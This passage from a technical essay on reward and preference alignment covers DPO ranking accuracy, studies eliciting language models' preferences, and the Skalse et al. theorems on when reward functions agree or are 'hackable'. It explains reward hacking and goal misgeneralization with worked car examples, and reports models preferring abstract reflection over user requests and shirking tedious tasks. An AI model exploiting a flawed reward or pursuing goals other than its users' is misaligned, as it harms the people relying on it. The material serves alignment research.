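$$\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)} = \frac{\pi_0(w)}{\pi_0(l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

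In the example, the starting ratio of *a* to *b* is 1 to 60. A reward gap of 1 means that about 73% of raters prefer *a*, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. The optimal ratio is therefore about 2.7 to 60, so *a* remains less likely than *b*.

On AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records how the raters' votes split, the ideal accuracy was usually much higher than the actual accuracy. With the correction for length, four preference-trained models scored 53% or 54%, while the ideal was between 73% and 98% (the median over a range of values of β). Without the correction, they scored between 40% and 42%, while the ideal was between 93% and 99%. The shortfall ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points, so the penalty explains only a small part of the disagreement.

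Most of the rest comes from where training stops. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the model began to overfit. The error DPO minimizes kept falling, but mainly because the model widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

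In the example of the three responses, DPO's error on the pair *a* and *b* starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69. At the optimal policy it is about 0.31, but *b* is still far more likely than *a*. Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes correct only when the error falls below a threshold, which for this pair is about 0.017.

These percentages describe older models, from 2024 and earlier, with around 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the DPO experiments used only one dataset. But the formula for the optimal policy doesn't depend on model size, so a low starting probability can still keep a preferred response unlikely in a larger model.

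It is also unclear whether higher ranking accuracy would be an improvement. Chen and colleagues measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's responses to a baseline's. Early in training, this win rate rose along with ranking accuracy. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They suggest that pushing apart the probabilities of the two responses in a pair damages the model's ability to write, which comes mostly from earlier training. The model may almost never write either response, so their order affects users much less than the quality of what it usually writes.

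### Asking the agent to choose

The choice ordering avoids several of these problems. An engineer can test whether the car ranks idle above crash by blocking the road so that success is impossible and seeing whether the car stays parked. The result doesn't depend on how often the car idles on a clear road, and the test doesn't require access to the reward function or the starting model.

With a language model, researchers can simply ask. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 models, which had to answer A or B. For most experiments they put each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a formula in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean, and the probability of picking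 *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s)$$

Here *d* is the mean utility of *x* minus that of *y*, and *s* is the square root of the sum of their variances. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time.

Larger models' answers fitted this formula better and contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, under 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes were cyclic. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They warn that reward models "should not be conflated with an LLM's own internal values". In effect, they reject the reward ordering in favour of the choice ordering.

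Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve *a* ln *N* + *b* for each country, where *N* is the number of lives. They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

The calculation can make a small difference between countries look large. If two countries share the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A model that hardly responds to the number of lives has a small *a*, so even a slight preference for one country produces an extreme exchange rate.

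### The dispute over stability

A month later Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argued that such answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. They repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o in two formats. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons, so all 11 countries ranked equally.

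They found similar instability in an opinion survey and in comparisons of cover letters. In the survey, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the answer's full text often shifted the answers of the five models they tested by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries. When models compared cover letters, their ratings changed depending on whether the prompt called them a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

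*Utility Engineering* anticipates part of this objection. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes pick A whichever option comes first, and they interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when no neutral answer is available. GPT-4o, for instance, answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a tie, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed similar across seven languages, several phrasings and different labels for the options.

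These checks answer the objection that the choices are random, but they all forced a choice between two options, so they don't explain why the ranking of countries disappeared when GPT-4o could say it had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues remark that a model may deny favouring one country if asked outright, so the neutral answers would probably not surprise them. A person can similarly call two brands equally good but nearly always buy the same one. Her statement and her purchases then give different orderings, and someone has to decide which counts. Of GPT-4o's two orderings, only the one in which all countries tie matches a person who values all lives equally.

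Experiments in 2026 have found both stability and instability in models' preferences. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models ranked films. Their rankings were very similar across repeated runs, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.93, and across different wordings of the question about which film was better. When the prompt asked for recommendations to a general audience, the correlation fell to about 0.3. This needn't be a fault, since a critic who loves slow films might also recommend something else to the public.

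Shifts in an agent's preferences are harder to excuse when the prompt's meaning stays the same. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines choices between short-term and long-term options in 30 models. Relabelling the options from a and b to x and y made little difference to most models at some time horizons. At others, the answers were less stable, and swapping the order of the options also changed them. The surrounding scenario could shift choices in opposite directions in different model families.

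Another way to test coherence is to ask for the same information in two forms. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies this test to models that judge on a person's behalf. If a model's judgments follow a single utility function for that person, the difference between its valuations of two items should equal the compensation figure it produces when comparing priced offers directly. The answers were inconsistent. A test for cycles can miss this kind of inconsistency, because two sets of answers can each be transitive and still disagree.

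### Choices with consequences

None of these answers has consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the task they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a task either *n* times or 2*n* times. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks had outputs of the same length, models generally chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

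Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models. When models chose between questions to answer, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. Part of this may reflect a habit of picking whichever option comes first or second, which produces cycles and is often found in weaker models. Without the most strongly affected models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for work tasks drawn from different occupations, and the latter could easily have been chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. The choices are indeed incoherent, but a trend that comes from a weakening position habit is weaker evidence that a ranking of tasks is forming. They also mention a study by Yamin and colleagues (2026), which found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences.

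*Social Priors* (2026) uses a procedure that addresses several of these objections. The model has to perform the task it picks, every pair appears in both orders, and the model can opt out. Opting out has a fixed utility of zero, so the results can show that a model would rather do neither task, which a simple choice between A and B can't show. The program reads the choice from the probabilities the model gives to the letters A and B, so it records both the strength and the direction of the preference.

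Even a real choice can be hard to interpret, because options differ in more than one way. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models chose which letters to read in a virtual environment where their actions also earned or cost them coins. The paper acknowledges that in some cases the models may have been choosing more coins over fewer, with no preference about the content of the letters. It also points out that if this explained all the choices, every model should have maximized its coins in every condition.

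In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a ranking that shows up in an agent's choices also affects anything else it does. They first elicited seven models' rankings of outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

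Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time against entries written for one it ranked low, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. Consequences also had some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

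Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of preferences that guide behaviour in other settings. Their result rules out the simplest account, in which a model has one set of goals and works harder whenever they are at stake. But an agent can prefer some outcomes without working harder for them. A conscientious translator does equally good work for clients she likes and clients she doesn't, and her choices between them would still reveal her preferences. Models' preferences also seem to have some effect on behaviour, since in *Value Leakage* (2026) how long models persisted at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

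### When the agent does not pursue its training reward

Suppose a car's training reward ranks every trajectory and every gamble exactly as a person does. In training, each destination happened to have a blue parking sign, and the car learned to drive to the nearest blue sign, which earned the highest possible return on every training route. In a new city, the car drives past the person's office and parks at a hospital with a blue sign. The reward function gives this trajectory a low return, as she would want, but the car no longer uses it.

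The reward therefore has to match the person's preferences, and the policy has to score well on that reward in the situations where the agent will be used. An agent can fall short because it lacks skill, like a car that aims for the office and takes a wrong turn. The car that follows blue signs drives competently, but towards something else. The choice ordering can show this, because the car picks the hospital if an engineer offers it the office without a sign and the hospital with one.

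Wang and colleagues report behaviour in language models that may be of this kind. They let models write freely, then constructed questions that call for similar answers, mostly abstract reflection. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every category of real user questions, including requests for technical help. Developers train models to be helpful assistants and reward many of them heavily for solving coding problems, so neither this preference nor the aversion to tedious work is an obvious result of the training objectives.

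The inference is tentative because Wang and colleagues had no access to the models as they were before preference training, so they couldn't tell which stage of training produced the preferences. A reward function can also favour something its designers never intended, so the models may be pursuing their training reward after all.

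## Exact conditions: from the same ordering to the same best policy

An agent might agree with a person about every gamble, or only about which policy is best. To compare these and the possibilities in between, suppose that a reward function represents the person's preferences, as it can when they satisfy the five axioms. Write *H*(*x*) for the return of a trajectory *x* under her reward function and *A*(*x*) for its return under the agent's. When *x* is a gamble or a policy, *H*(*x*) and *A*(*x*) are expected returns. The main candidates for a matching condition are:

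- Same ordering of gambles: for all gambles *x* and *y*, *H*(*x*) ≥ *H*(*y*) if and only if *A*(*x*) ≥ *A*(*y*).
- Same ordering of policies: for all policies *x* and *y* in one particular environment, *H*(*x*) ≥ *H*(*y*) if and only if *A*(*x*) ≥ *A*(*y*).
- Same ordering of sure trajectories: for all single trajectories *x* and *y*, *H*(*x*) ≥ *H*(*y*) if and only if *A*(*x*) ≥ *A*(*y*).
- No reversals: there are no policies *x* and *y* with *A*(*y*) > *A*(*x*) and *H*(*y*) < *H*(*x*). No change of policy is an improvement by the agent's reward and a loss by the person's.
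- Same optimal policies: a policy is optimal under *A* if and only if it is optimal under *H*.
- Value alignment: from every state, the policy that the agent actually follows has an expected return, by the person's reward, within ε of the best possible. If ε is zero, the policy is optimal.
- Unanimity: if everyone with a stake in the outcome strictly prefers trajectory *x* to trajectory *y*, then *A*(*x*) > *A*(*y*).

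The conditions are listed roughly from strictest to loosest, but not every condition implies the ones after it. An agent can agree with a person about all policies in an environment and disagree about trajectories that are certain to occur, or the other way round.

### Why gambles fix the numbers

If success returns 10 and idling returns 0, the three sure journeys rank in the same order whether a crash returns −50 or −100. But the icy drive, with its 10% chance of a crash, has an expected return of 4 when a crash returns −50 and −1 when it returns −100, so only the first favours setting off. Driving and staying parked are equally good at a crash risk of 1 in 6 with a crash return of −50, and at 1 in 11 with −100. At any risk between these, the two crash returns favour opposite choices.

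To agree about every gamble, the person and the agent need the same break-even points everywhere, which leaves very little freedom in the numbers. Suppose her returns are 10, 0 and −50, and the agent's reward gives 3 for success and −9 for a crash. By her reward, staying parked is exactly as good as a gamble with a 5/6 chance of success and a 1/6 chance of a crash. If the agent agrees, its return for staying parked can only be

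$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times(-9) = 1$$

The agent's returns are then 3, 1 and −9, which are her returns multiplied by 0.2, plus 1.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result in the same way. Among the trajectories from a given starting state, take the best and the worst by her reward. (Both exist if there are finitely many states and actions and the discount factor is below 1.) For any other trajectory τ, there is a probability *p* such that she is indifferent between τ and a gamble that yields the best trajectory with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The agent has to be indifferent too, so *A*(τ) lies the same fraction of the way from the agent's return for the worst to its return for the best. Hence

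$$A(\tau) = c\,H(\tau) + d, \qquad c > 0$$

for every trajectory from that state. This is the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, applied to returns.

Agreement about gambles implies agreement about sure trajectories, because a sure trajectory is a gamble that yields one trajectory with probability 1. It also implies agreement about policies in every environment, but Skalse and Abate show by counterexample that the converse is false.

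Suppose the car's only decision is whether to set off, and if it does, chance determines whether it ends up at the office or at the car park next door. The person's returns are 10 for the office and 5 for the car park, the agent's are 5 and 10, and staying parked at home returns 0 under both. Setting off has a positive expected return under both reward functions, whatever the chances of reaching each place. The person and the agent therefore rank all policies the same way, although they disagree about which destination is better. Comparing policies cannot reveal this disagreement, because no policy lets the car choose between the destinations.

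### When two rewards order policies alike

Skalse and Abate describe exactly when two reward functions order all policies the same way in a single environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the discount factor is below 1. The orderings then match if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states can turn one reward function into the other.

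Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, for example turning 10, 0 and −50 into 1, 0 and −5. This multiplies every expected return by that number too, so their order stays the same.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to each state *s* and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′. If γ is 0.9 and the car drives from home to a halfway point for a reward of 0, then to the office for a reward of 10, the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. With a potential of 10 at the halfway point and 0 everywhere else, the first reward becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the second becomes 10 − 10 = 0, so the return is still 9. If the car crashes on the second step instead, shaping changes the rewards from 0 and −50 to 9 and −60, and the return is −45 either way.

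Shaping therefore moves reward earlier or later without changing the total. The car gets a bonus for reaching the halfway point and loses it on leaving. Under the faulty reward, the robot in the grid lost nothing when it stepped away from the goal.

Redistribution over next states applies when chance decides where a step leads. Only the average reward for the step matters to the ordering of policies. On the icy road, suppose the agent's reward gives 2 for arriving and 22 for crashing. The average for setting off is

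$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 22 = 4$$

which is the same as with 10 and −50. Every policy on this road has the same expected return under both reward functions, yet the agent's reward ranks crashing above arriving. The same ordering of policies therefore doesn't imply the same ordering of sure trajectories.

This kind of agreement can break down when the environment changes. If the chance of a crash rises to 20%, setting off is worth −2 under the person's reward and 6 under the agent's. Skalse and Abate give a similar example on a slippery grid, where a move to the right may drift diagonally up or down. Two reward functions that both favour moving right on the slippery grid can favour opposite directions once it is no longer slippery.

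A small change in the discount factor can do the same through shaping. Suppose an agent can go to a destination directly or through an intermediate stop, and the stop has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets a bonus of 900 for going to the stop and later loses 1,000, which is discounted to 900, so the two cancel. If γ falls to 0.89 but the bonus stays at 900, the loss is discounted to 890. The route through the stop then gains 10, which may be enough to make it the best route.

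In an environment without chance, redistribution can only change the rewards for steps that never happen. That leaves only scaling and shaping. So from a single starting state, agreement about all policies does imply agreement about all possible trajectories and all gambles over them.

No other change to the reward preserves the ordering of policies. A policy's expected return is the sum of each step's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that step, so it is a linear function of these counts. Two linear functions that rank all policies the same way can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Skalse and Abate then show that two different reward functions assign the same expected returns only if they differ by shaping, redistribution or both.

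### The need for a common starting point

Potential shaping lowers the return of every trajectory by the potential of its first state. In the halfway-point example, the car started at home, where the potential was 0, so its returns didn't change. If home had a potential of 2, the return of every journey from home would fall by 2. Even a car that never moved would receive 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 from shaping at each step, which adds up to −2 after discounting if it waits forever.

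Suppose instead that the car starts half the time at home, with a potential of 0, and half the time at a depot, with a potential of 20. If arriving from the depot originally returned 10, it returns −10 after shaping, which is less than the 0 for staying parked at home. Shaping has reversed the ranking of these two trajectories but preserved the ordering of policies, because every policy faces the same mixture of starting states and so loses 10 on average. However, comparing one policy starting from the depot with another starting from home could give a different result after shaping.

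Skalse and Abate note that if two reward functions order policies the same way under one starting distribution, they do so under every other, as long as both policies being compared face the same one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that agreement about gambles that mix trajectories from several starting states also requires the potential to be the same at every starting state.

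### What agreement about sure trajectories leaves open

Two reward functions can order sure trajectories the same way but order policies differently, as the crash returns of −50 and −100 show. On the icy road, they even disagree about which policy is best. If the environment is deterministic, the best trajectory from a given start is the same under both reward functions, so a car that can reliably produce it will please the person. The person and the agent can still disagree about policies that randomize, such as one that arrives nine times in ten and crashes on purpose otherwise.

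A ranking of sure trajectories can also reveal more when the trajectories are longer. Suppose rewards add up from day to day, and the car is repaired overnight after a crash. A week with six arrivals and one crash is worth 10 if the crash return is −50, and −40 if it is −100. The two reward functions now disagree about whether that week is better than a week parked at home, even though no chance is involved. Adding up rewards weighs one crash against several arrivals, much as a gamble does.

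Skalse and colleagues showed in 2023 that in some environments, the exact ordering of all possible segments determines the reward up to multiplication by a positive constant, except for rewards on steps that can't happen. In others, it determines little more than the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are positive, negative or zero.

### Why a reward cannot safely blur distinctions

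A person may not need exact agreement about policies. She might accept a simpler reward that ignored some of her distinctions, as long as it never contradicted her. The no-reversals condition allows this by letting the agent's reward treat two policies as equal when she prefers one of them.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if there is at least one reversal between them, and unhackable otherwise. The name refers to reward hacking, in which an agent earns more of an imperfect reward while doing worse by the standard the reward was meant to capture.

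Suppose the agent's returns are 10 for arriving and 0 for both staying parked and crashing, while the person's are still 10, 0 and −50. The agent's reward doesn't reverse the person's ranking of any two of the three sure journeys, but it no longer distinguishes staying parked from crashing. A policy that arrives half the time and crashes half the time is worth 5 by the agent's reward and −20 by the person's, while staying parked is worth 0 by both. Switching from staying parked to this policy therefore increases the agent's expected return but leaves the person much worse off.

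Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If two reward functions have no reversals over the set of all stochastic policies, either they order all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. (A trivial reward passes because it never counts any change as an improvement, but it also gives the agent no reason to do anything the person wants.)

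The proof is easiest for policies that can make a random choice at the start and remember it. Suppose neither reward is trivial and there are no reversals. Then some policy is best under both rewards. If the person's best policy is not also best under the agent's reward, switching to the agent's best policy does better under the agent's reward. Since there are no reversals, the switch can't do worse under the person's reward, so the agent's best policy is also best for the person. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both rewards.

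A mixture of the two follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture improves steadily under both rewards. Any other policy π is exactly as good as the mixture with λ = α under the person's reward, and the mixture with λ = β under the agent's. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which is a reversal. So α must equal β for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

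For example, suppose the car can also crash on purpose, and a crash has a return of −50 under the person's reward and −100 under the agent's. Staying parked is as good as the mixture with λ ≈ 0.83 under her reward and λ ≈ 0.91 under the agent's. At λ = 0.87, the mixture is worth 2.2 under her reward but −4.3 under the agent's, so only she prefers it to staying parked.

Ordinary policies choose an action from the current state alone, so their choices can't depend on an earlier coin toss. In a hallway, a policy that tosses a coin once to choose between "always go left" and "always go right" keeps going in one direction, while a policy that moves left or right with equal probability in each state wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues therefore use visit counts for the general proof. The visit counts of all stochastic policies fill a region with volume, and expected return is a linear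 function on it. Unless two such functions increase in exactly the same direction, some movement within the region raises one and lowers the other.

The same argument applies to any set of policies that contains a region with volume, however small. The policies that are nearly optimal by the agent's reward form such a set, and so do the policies that are nearly deterministic. The no-reversals condition therefore still holds only for equivalent or trivial rewards if we consider only nearly deterministic policies, or only nearly optimal ones on the grounds that a well-trained agent will follow no others.

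### Policy sets where blurring is possible

The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. For any such set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, and for any reward function, there is another non-trivial reward that orders the policies differently but never puts any pair in the opposite order. One can find such a reward by gradually changing the original towards one that reverses some pair. The first pair to reverse must tie before it does, and one can choose the path so that the reward at that point isn't trivial.

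Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans some of the three rooms in a house. If the person values each room at 1 and the robot's reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, there are no reversals. If the robot's reward is also 0 for the bedroom, there is one reversal. The robot gets more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the person would rather have the bedroom and kitchen clean.

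Rounding off the values of the rooms can also be harmless or harmful. Suppose the robot's reward is 1 for every room. If the person's values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the rounding doesn't reverse any of her preferences. But if the kitchen is worth 3 to her, she prefers a clean kitchen to a clean attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, while the robot gets more reward for cleaning the two rooms. Whether a simplification is safe depends on how the ignored differences add up, which is hard to judge without knowing the person's reward function.

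Some infinite sets without volume also allow blurring. Suppose the car can either complete the drive or choose any mixture of staying parked and crashing. The agent's return is 10 for completing the drive and 0 for staying parked or crashing, so every mixture is worth 0. Under the person's reward, the mixtures are worth between −50 and 0. Completing the drive is worth more than any mixture under both rewards, so there are no reversals.

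On restricted sets like these, the no-reversals condition guarantees that one set of optimal policies contains the other, but not that the two sets are the same. If the agent's returns are 0 for success, 0 for idle and −50 for crash, nothing is reversed among the three sure journeys, but staying parked is now as good as arriving. The person's best policy is therefore only tied for best under the agent's reward.

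### How much the no-reversals theorem shows

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards "are almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it. The first half of their conclusion seems right, because a reward fitted to a limited number of human answers will almost never be exactly equivalent to the person's, so the two will rank some policies in opposite orders.

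The second half is less secure, because the theorem doesn't cover how large the reversals are or whether training will reach them. If the person's crash return is −50 and the agent's is −50.001, the two rewards are hackable, but the reversals involve tiny losses. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". The definition also counts behaviour that the person would love but that scores low under the agent's reward, which is rarely a danger. They note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them.

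Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition of hackable rewards in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. It applies only to rewards that correlate with the person's under some reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes it is worse than the reference policy by the person's reward. This requires one comparison instead of one for every pair of policies. But if the reference policy is poor, an agent can do at least as well and still be far from what the person wants.

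### The same best policies

If two reward functions order all policies the same way, they have the same optimal policies. The converse is false. For example, a reward function that returns 10 for success, −50 for idle and 0 for crash swaps only the two outcomes the human ranks below success. On a clear road, it therefore has the same optimal policies as the human's reward function, but it orders some other policies differently.

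The reward can change in many more ways if only the optimal policies have to stay the same. Skalse and Abate show that each state can be given any new value, as long as the rewards are set so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less. For example, suppose a car makes a single journey from home, and the new value of being at home is 7. Arriving must then return 7, while staying parked and crashing can each return any smaller amount, and it doesn't matter which of the two returns more.

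Skalse and Abate call a policy optimal only if it takes a best action in every state. This is stricter than requiring the highest expected return from the start, since a policy can achieve that and still act badly in states it never reaches. For example, a driving policy that would hit a pedestrian can still earn the highest expected return on a test track where no pedestrian ever appears, but it isn't optimal by Skalse and Abate's definition.

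Matching optimal policies is enough only if training finds one of them. With returns of 10 for reaching the office, −50 for staying at home and 0 for crashing, a car that hasn't yet learned to reach the office does better by crashing than by staying at home.

### Judging the policy itself

The conditions so far compare reward functions, which makes them hard to apply to an agent without one. Value alignment avoids this by applying the person's reward to the agent's policy. Let *V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) be the expected return from state *s* onwards, by the person's reward, if the agent follows π, and let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest that any policy could achieve. The condition is

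$$V^{\pi}(s) \ge V^{*}(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) study how to test for this kind of alignment, both exactly and approximately. If the agent's reward has the same optimal policies as the person's, and the agent follows one of them, the condition holds with ε = 0. If the agent does not follow an optimal policy, the condition can fail, as when a self-driving car has a perfect reward function but drives badly.

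The converse also fails. Suppose the agent's reward is 0 for both success and idle, and −50 for a crash. Training happens to produce a car that always completes the drive. This policy is optimal under the person's reward, but staying parked is equally good under the agent's reward, so another round of training could produce a car that always stays parked.

Skalse and colleagues point out that value alignment is also independent of the no-reversals condition. A trivial reward has no reversals but is compatible with any policy, including one that always crashes.

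A weaker version of value alignment limits only the regret from the start, which is how far the policy's expected return falls below that of the best available policy. Suppose a car drives perfectly along its usual route but would crash on a side road that it never takes. Its regret from the start is zero, but unless ε is large, it fails the stronger condition, which limits regret in every state. If roadworks later force the car onto the side road, it will crash.

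The size of ε means little by itself, because the person's returns have no natural unit. With her crash return at −100, setting off on the icy road has a regret of 1. Doubling all her returns would represent the same preferences, but the regret would be 2. One way to interpret the regret is to compare it with the gap between arriving and staying parked, which is 10 on the original scale. A regret of 1 is then as bad for her as shifting ten percentage points of probability from arriving to staying parked.

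Checking every state is rarely possible, because tasks like autonomous driving can have far too many (*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, 2024). Brown and colleagues therefore propose a "driver's test", a small set of queries that a person could put to any agent. They analyse exact tests for rational agents, and heuristic and approximate tests in grid worlds and a simulated driving task. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of queries can verify alignment across infinitely many environments.

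The three car journeys show how this is possible. If an agent chooses between gambles by expected return and ranks the journeys as the person does, a single break-even risk determines the rest of its choices. If that risk is 5% for both of them, they agree about every road. But this conclusion depends on the agent choosing by expected return. An agent that had only learned the right answer to the break-even question could still behave differently on another road.

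### Pairs on which everyone agrees

Every condition that uses *H* requires knowing a person's reward function, or at least a good deal about her ordering. Knox's unanimity condition requires much less. The reward function only has to rank pairs of trajectories as the stakeholders do when they all agree on the ranking.

A reward function satisfies unanimity if it agrees with at least one stakeholder about all sure trajectories, because that stakeholder shares every unanimous preference. When people disagree, a reward function can satisfy unanimity without agreeing with a particular stakeholder, because unanimity doesn't settle the disputed pairs. Unanimity also doesn't restrict how the reward function treats risk. For example, crash returns of −50 and −100 both put the three journeys in the agreed order. Matching optimal policies doesn't guarantee unanimity either, as the returns of 10, −50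 and 0 show.

Such a weak condition is useful for finding faults, because a reward function that fails it is wrong by everyone's standards. Knox and his colleagues reviewed 19 papers and obtained a complete description of the driving reward function in ten. Nine of those allowed a comparison between a crash and staying parked, and seven of the nine failed the condition.

Knox's lecture includes a reward function from a 2019 paper by Min and colleagues that clearly shows how a reward can go wrong. It gives (*v* − 40)/40 for driving at *v* km/h, within an allowed range of 40 to 80, and subtracts 10 for a collision. At 80 km/h the car receives 1 per step. Without discounting, the reward from eleven steps at that speed outweighs the penalty for a crash.

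By contrast, a 2018 reward function by Isele and colleagues for crossing intersections gives 1 for reaching the other side and nothing for progress along the way. It subtracts 0.01 for every step and 10 for a collision. A stationary car would have to wait about 1,000 steps before its step penalties equaled the penalty for a collision.

A reward function can pass the unanimity test and still handle risk badly, so Knox and his colleagues also calculated indifference points, the crash risks at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If we ignore discounting and the small time penalty, Isele and colleagues' rewards of 1 for success and −10 for a crash break even at one crash in 11 attempts.

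Knox converts these points into kilometres per collision to compare them with human drivers. Suppose a full drive is 10 km long and a crash happens halfway. With returns of 10, 0 and −50, five arrivals and one crash cancel out, so the reward function breaks even at 55 km per collision. With a crash return of −100, it breaks even at 105 km. To reach 100,000 km per collision, the crash return would have to be about −100,000.

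The comparison groups in Knox's lecture are US drivers in their fifties, US drivers aged 16 and 17, and drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. He lists undesired risk tolerance among the failures the audit found. The method only works for the two reward functions that passed the first test, because when a crash ranks above staying parked, no risk is high enough to make staying parked the better choice.

A large enough penalty doesn't always solve the problem in practice, because some programs clip rewards to a fixed range, as Knox warns. If an engineer sets the rewards to −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving, and the program clips them to between −1 and 1, the break-even risk becomes one crash in two drives.

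The audit also found that 13 of the 19 papers added rewards to guide learning, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Eight of the reward functions with such additions were fully described, and none of them used a recognized method of preserving the ordering of policies, such as potential shaping. The added rewards can therefore change which policy is best, though they don't always.

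The audit covers reward functions published before 2023, so it can't show how common these faults are in current driving systems. It is still good evidence that experts can write a reward function that violates a preference they almost certainly hold. Most of the published descriptions were also too incomplete for a reader to check. For nine of the ten papers they describe fully, Knox and his colleagues had to write to the researchers to get missing details of the problem.

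## Degrees of agreement between two orderings

Nearly every learned reward fails the strict conditions, so an engineer often has to choose between two imperfect reward functions and needs to know which is closer to the person's ordering. "Closer" could mean that the rankings agree on more pairs, that the returns behind them are more similar, or that the person loses less when the agent maximizes its own reward. The engineer can get very different answers depending on which of these is measured.

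### Counting the pairs that agree

Muslimani and colleagues count pairs. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient starts from a list of trajectories or gambles that a person has ranked. It ranks the same list by expected return and compares the two rankings using Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and *Y*₀ is the number that only the person ties. The result runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, it is twice the share of pairs on which the rankings agree, minus one.

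Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient by adding the icy drive to the three car journeys. The person ranks success first, then staying parked, then the icy drive, then the certain crash. The reward function assigns them returns of 10, 0, 4 and −50 respectively, so it ranks the icy drive above staying parked. Five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

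Ties also lower the coefficient. If a reward function gives 10 for success and 0 for both other journeys, it orders two of the three sure pairs correctly and ties the third, so its coefficient is 2/√6 ≈ 0.82.

A crash return of −100 puts all four items in the person's order, so the coefficient is 1. Any other crash return below −90 also gives a coefficient of 1. These reward functions rank smaller risks differently, but the coefficient measures agreement only on the four items in the list.

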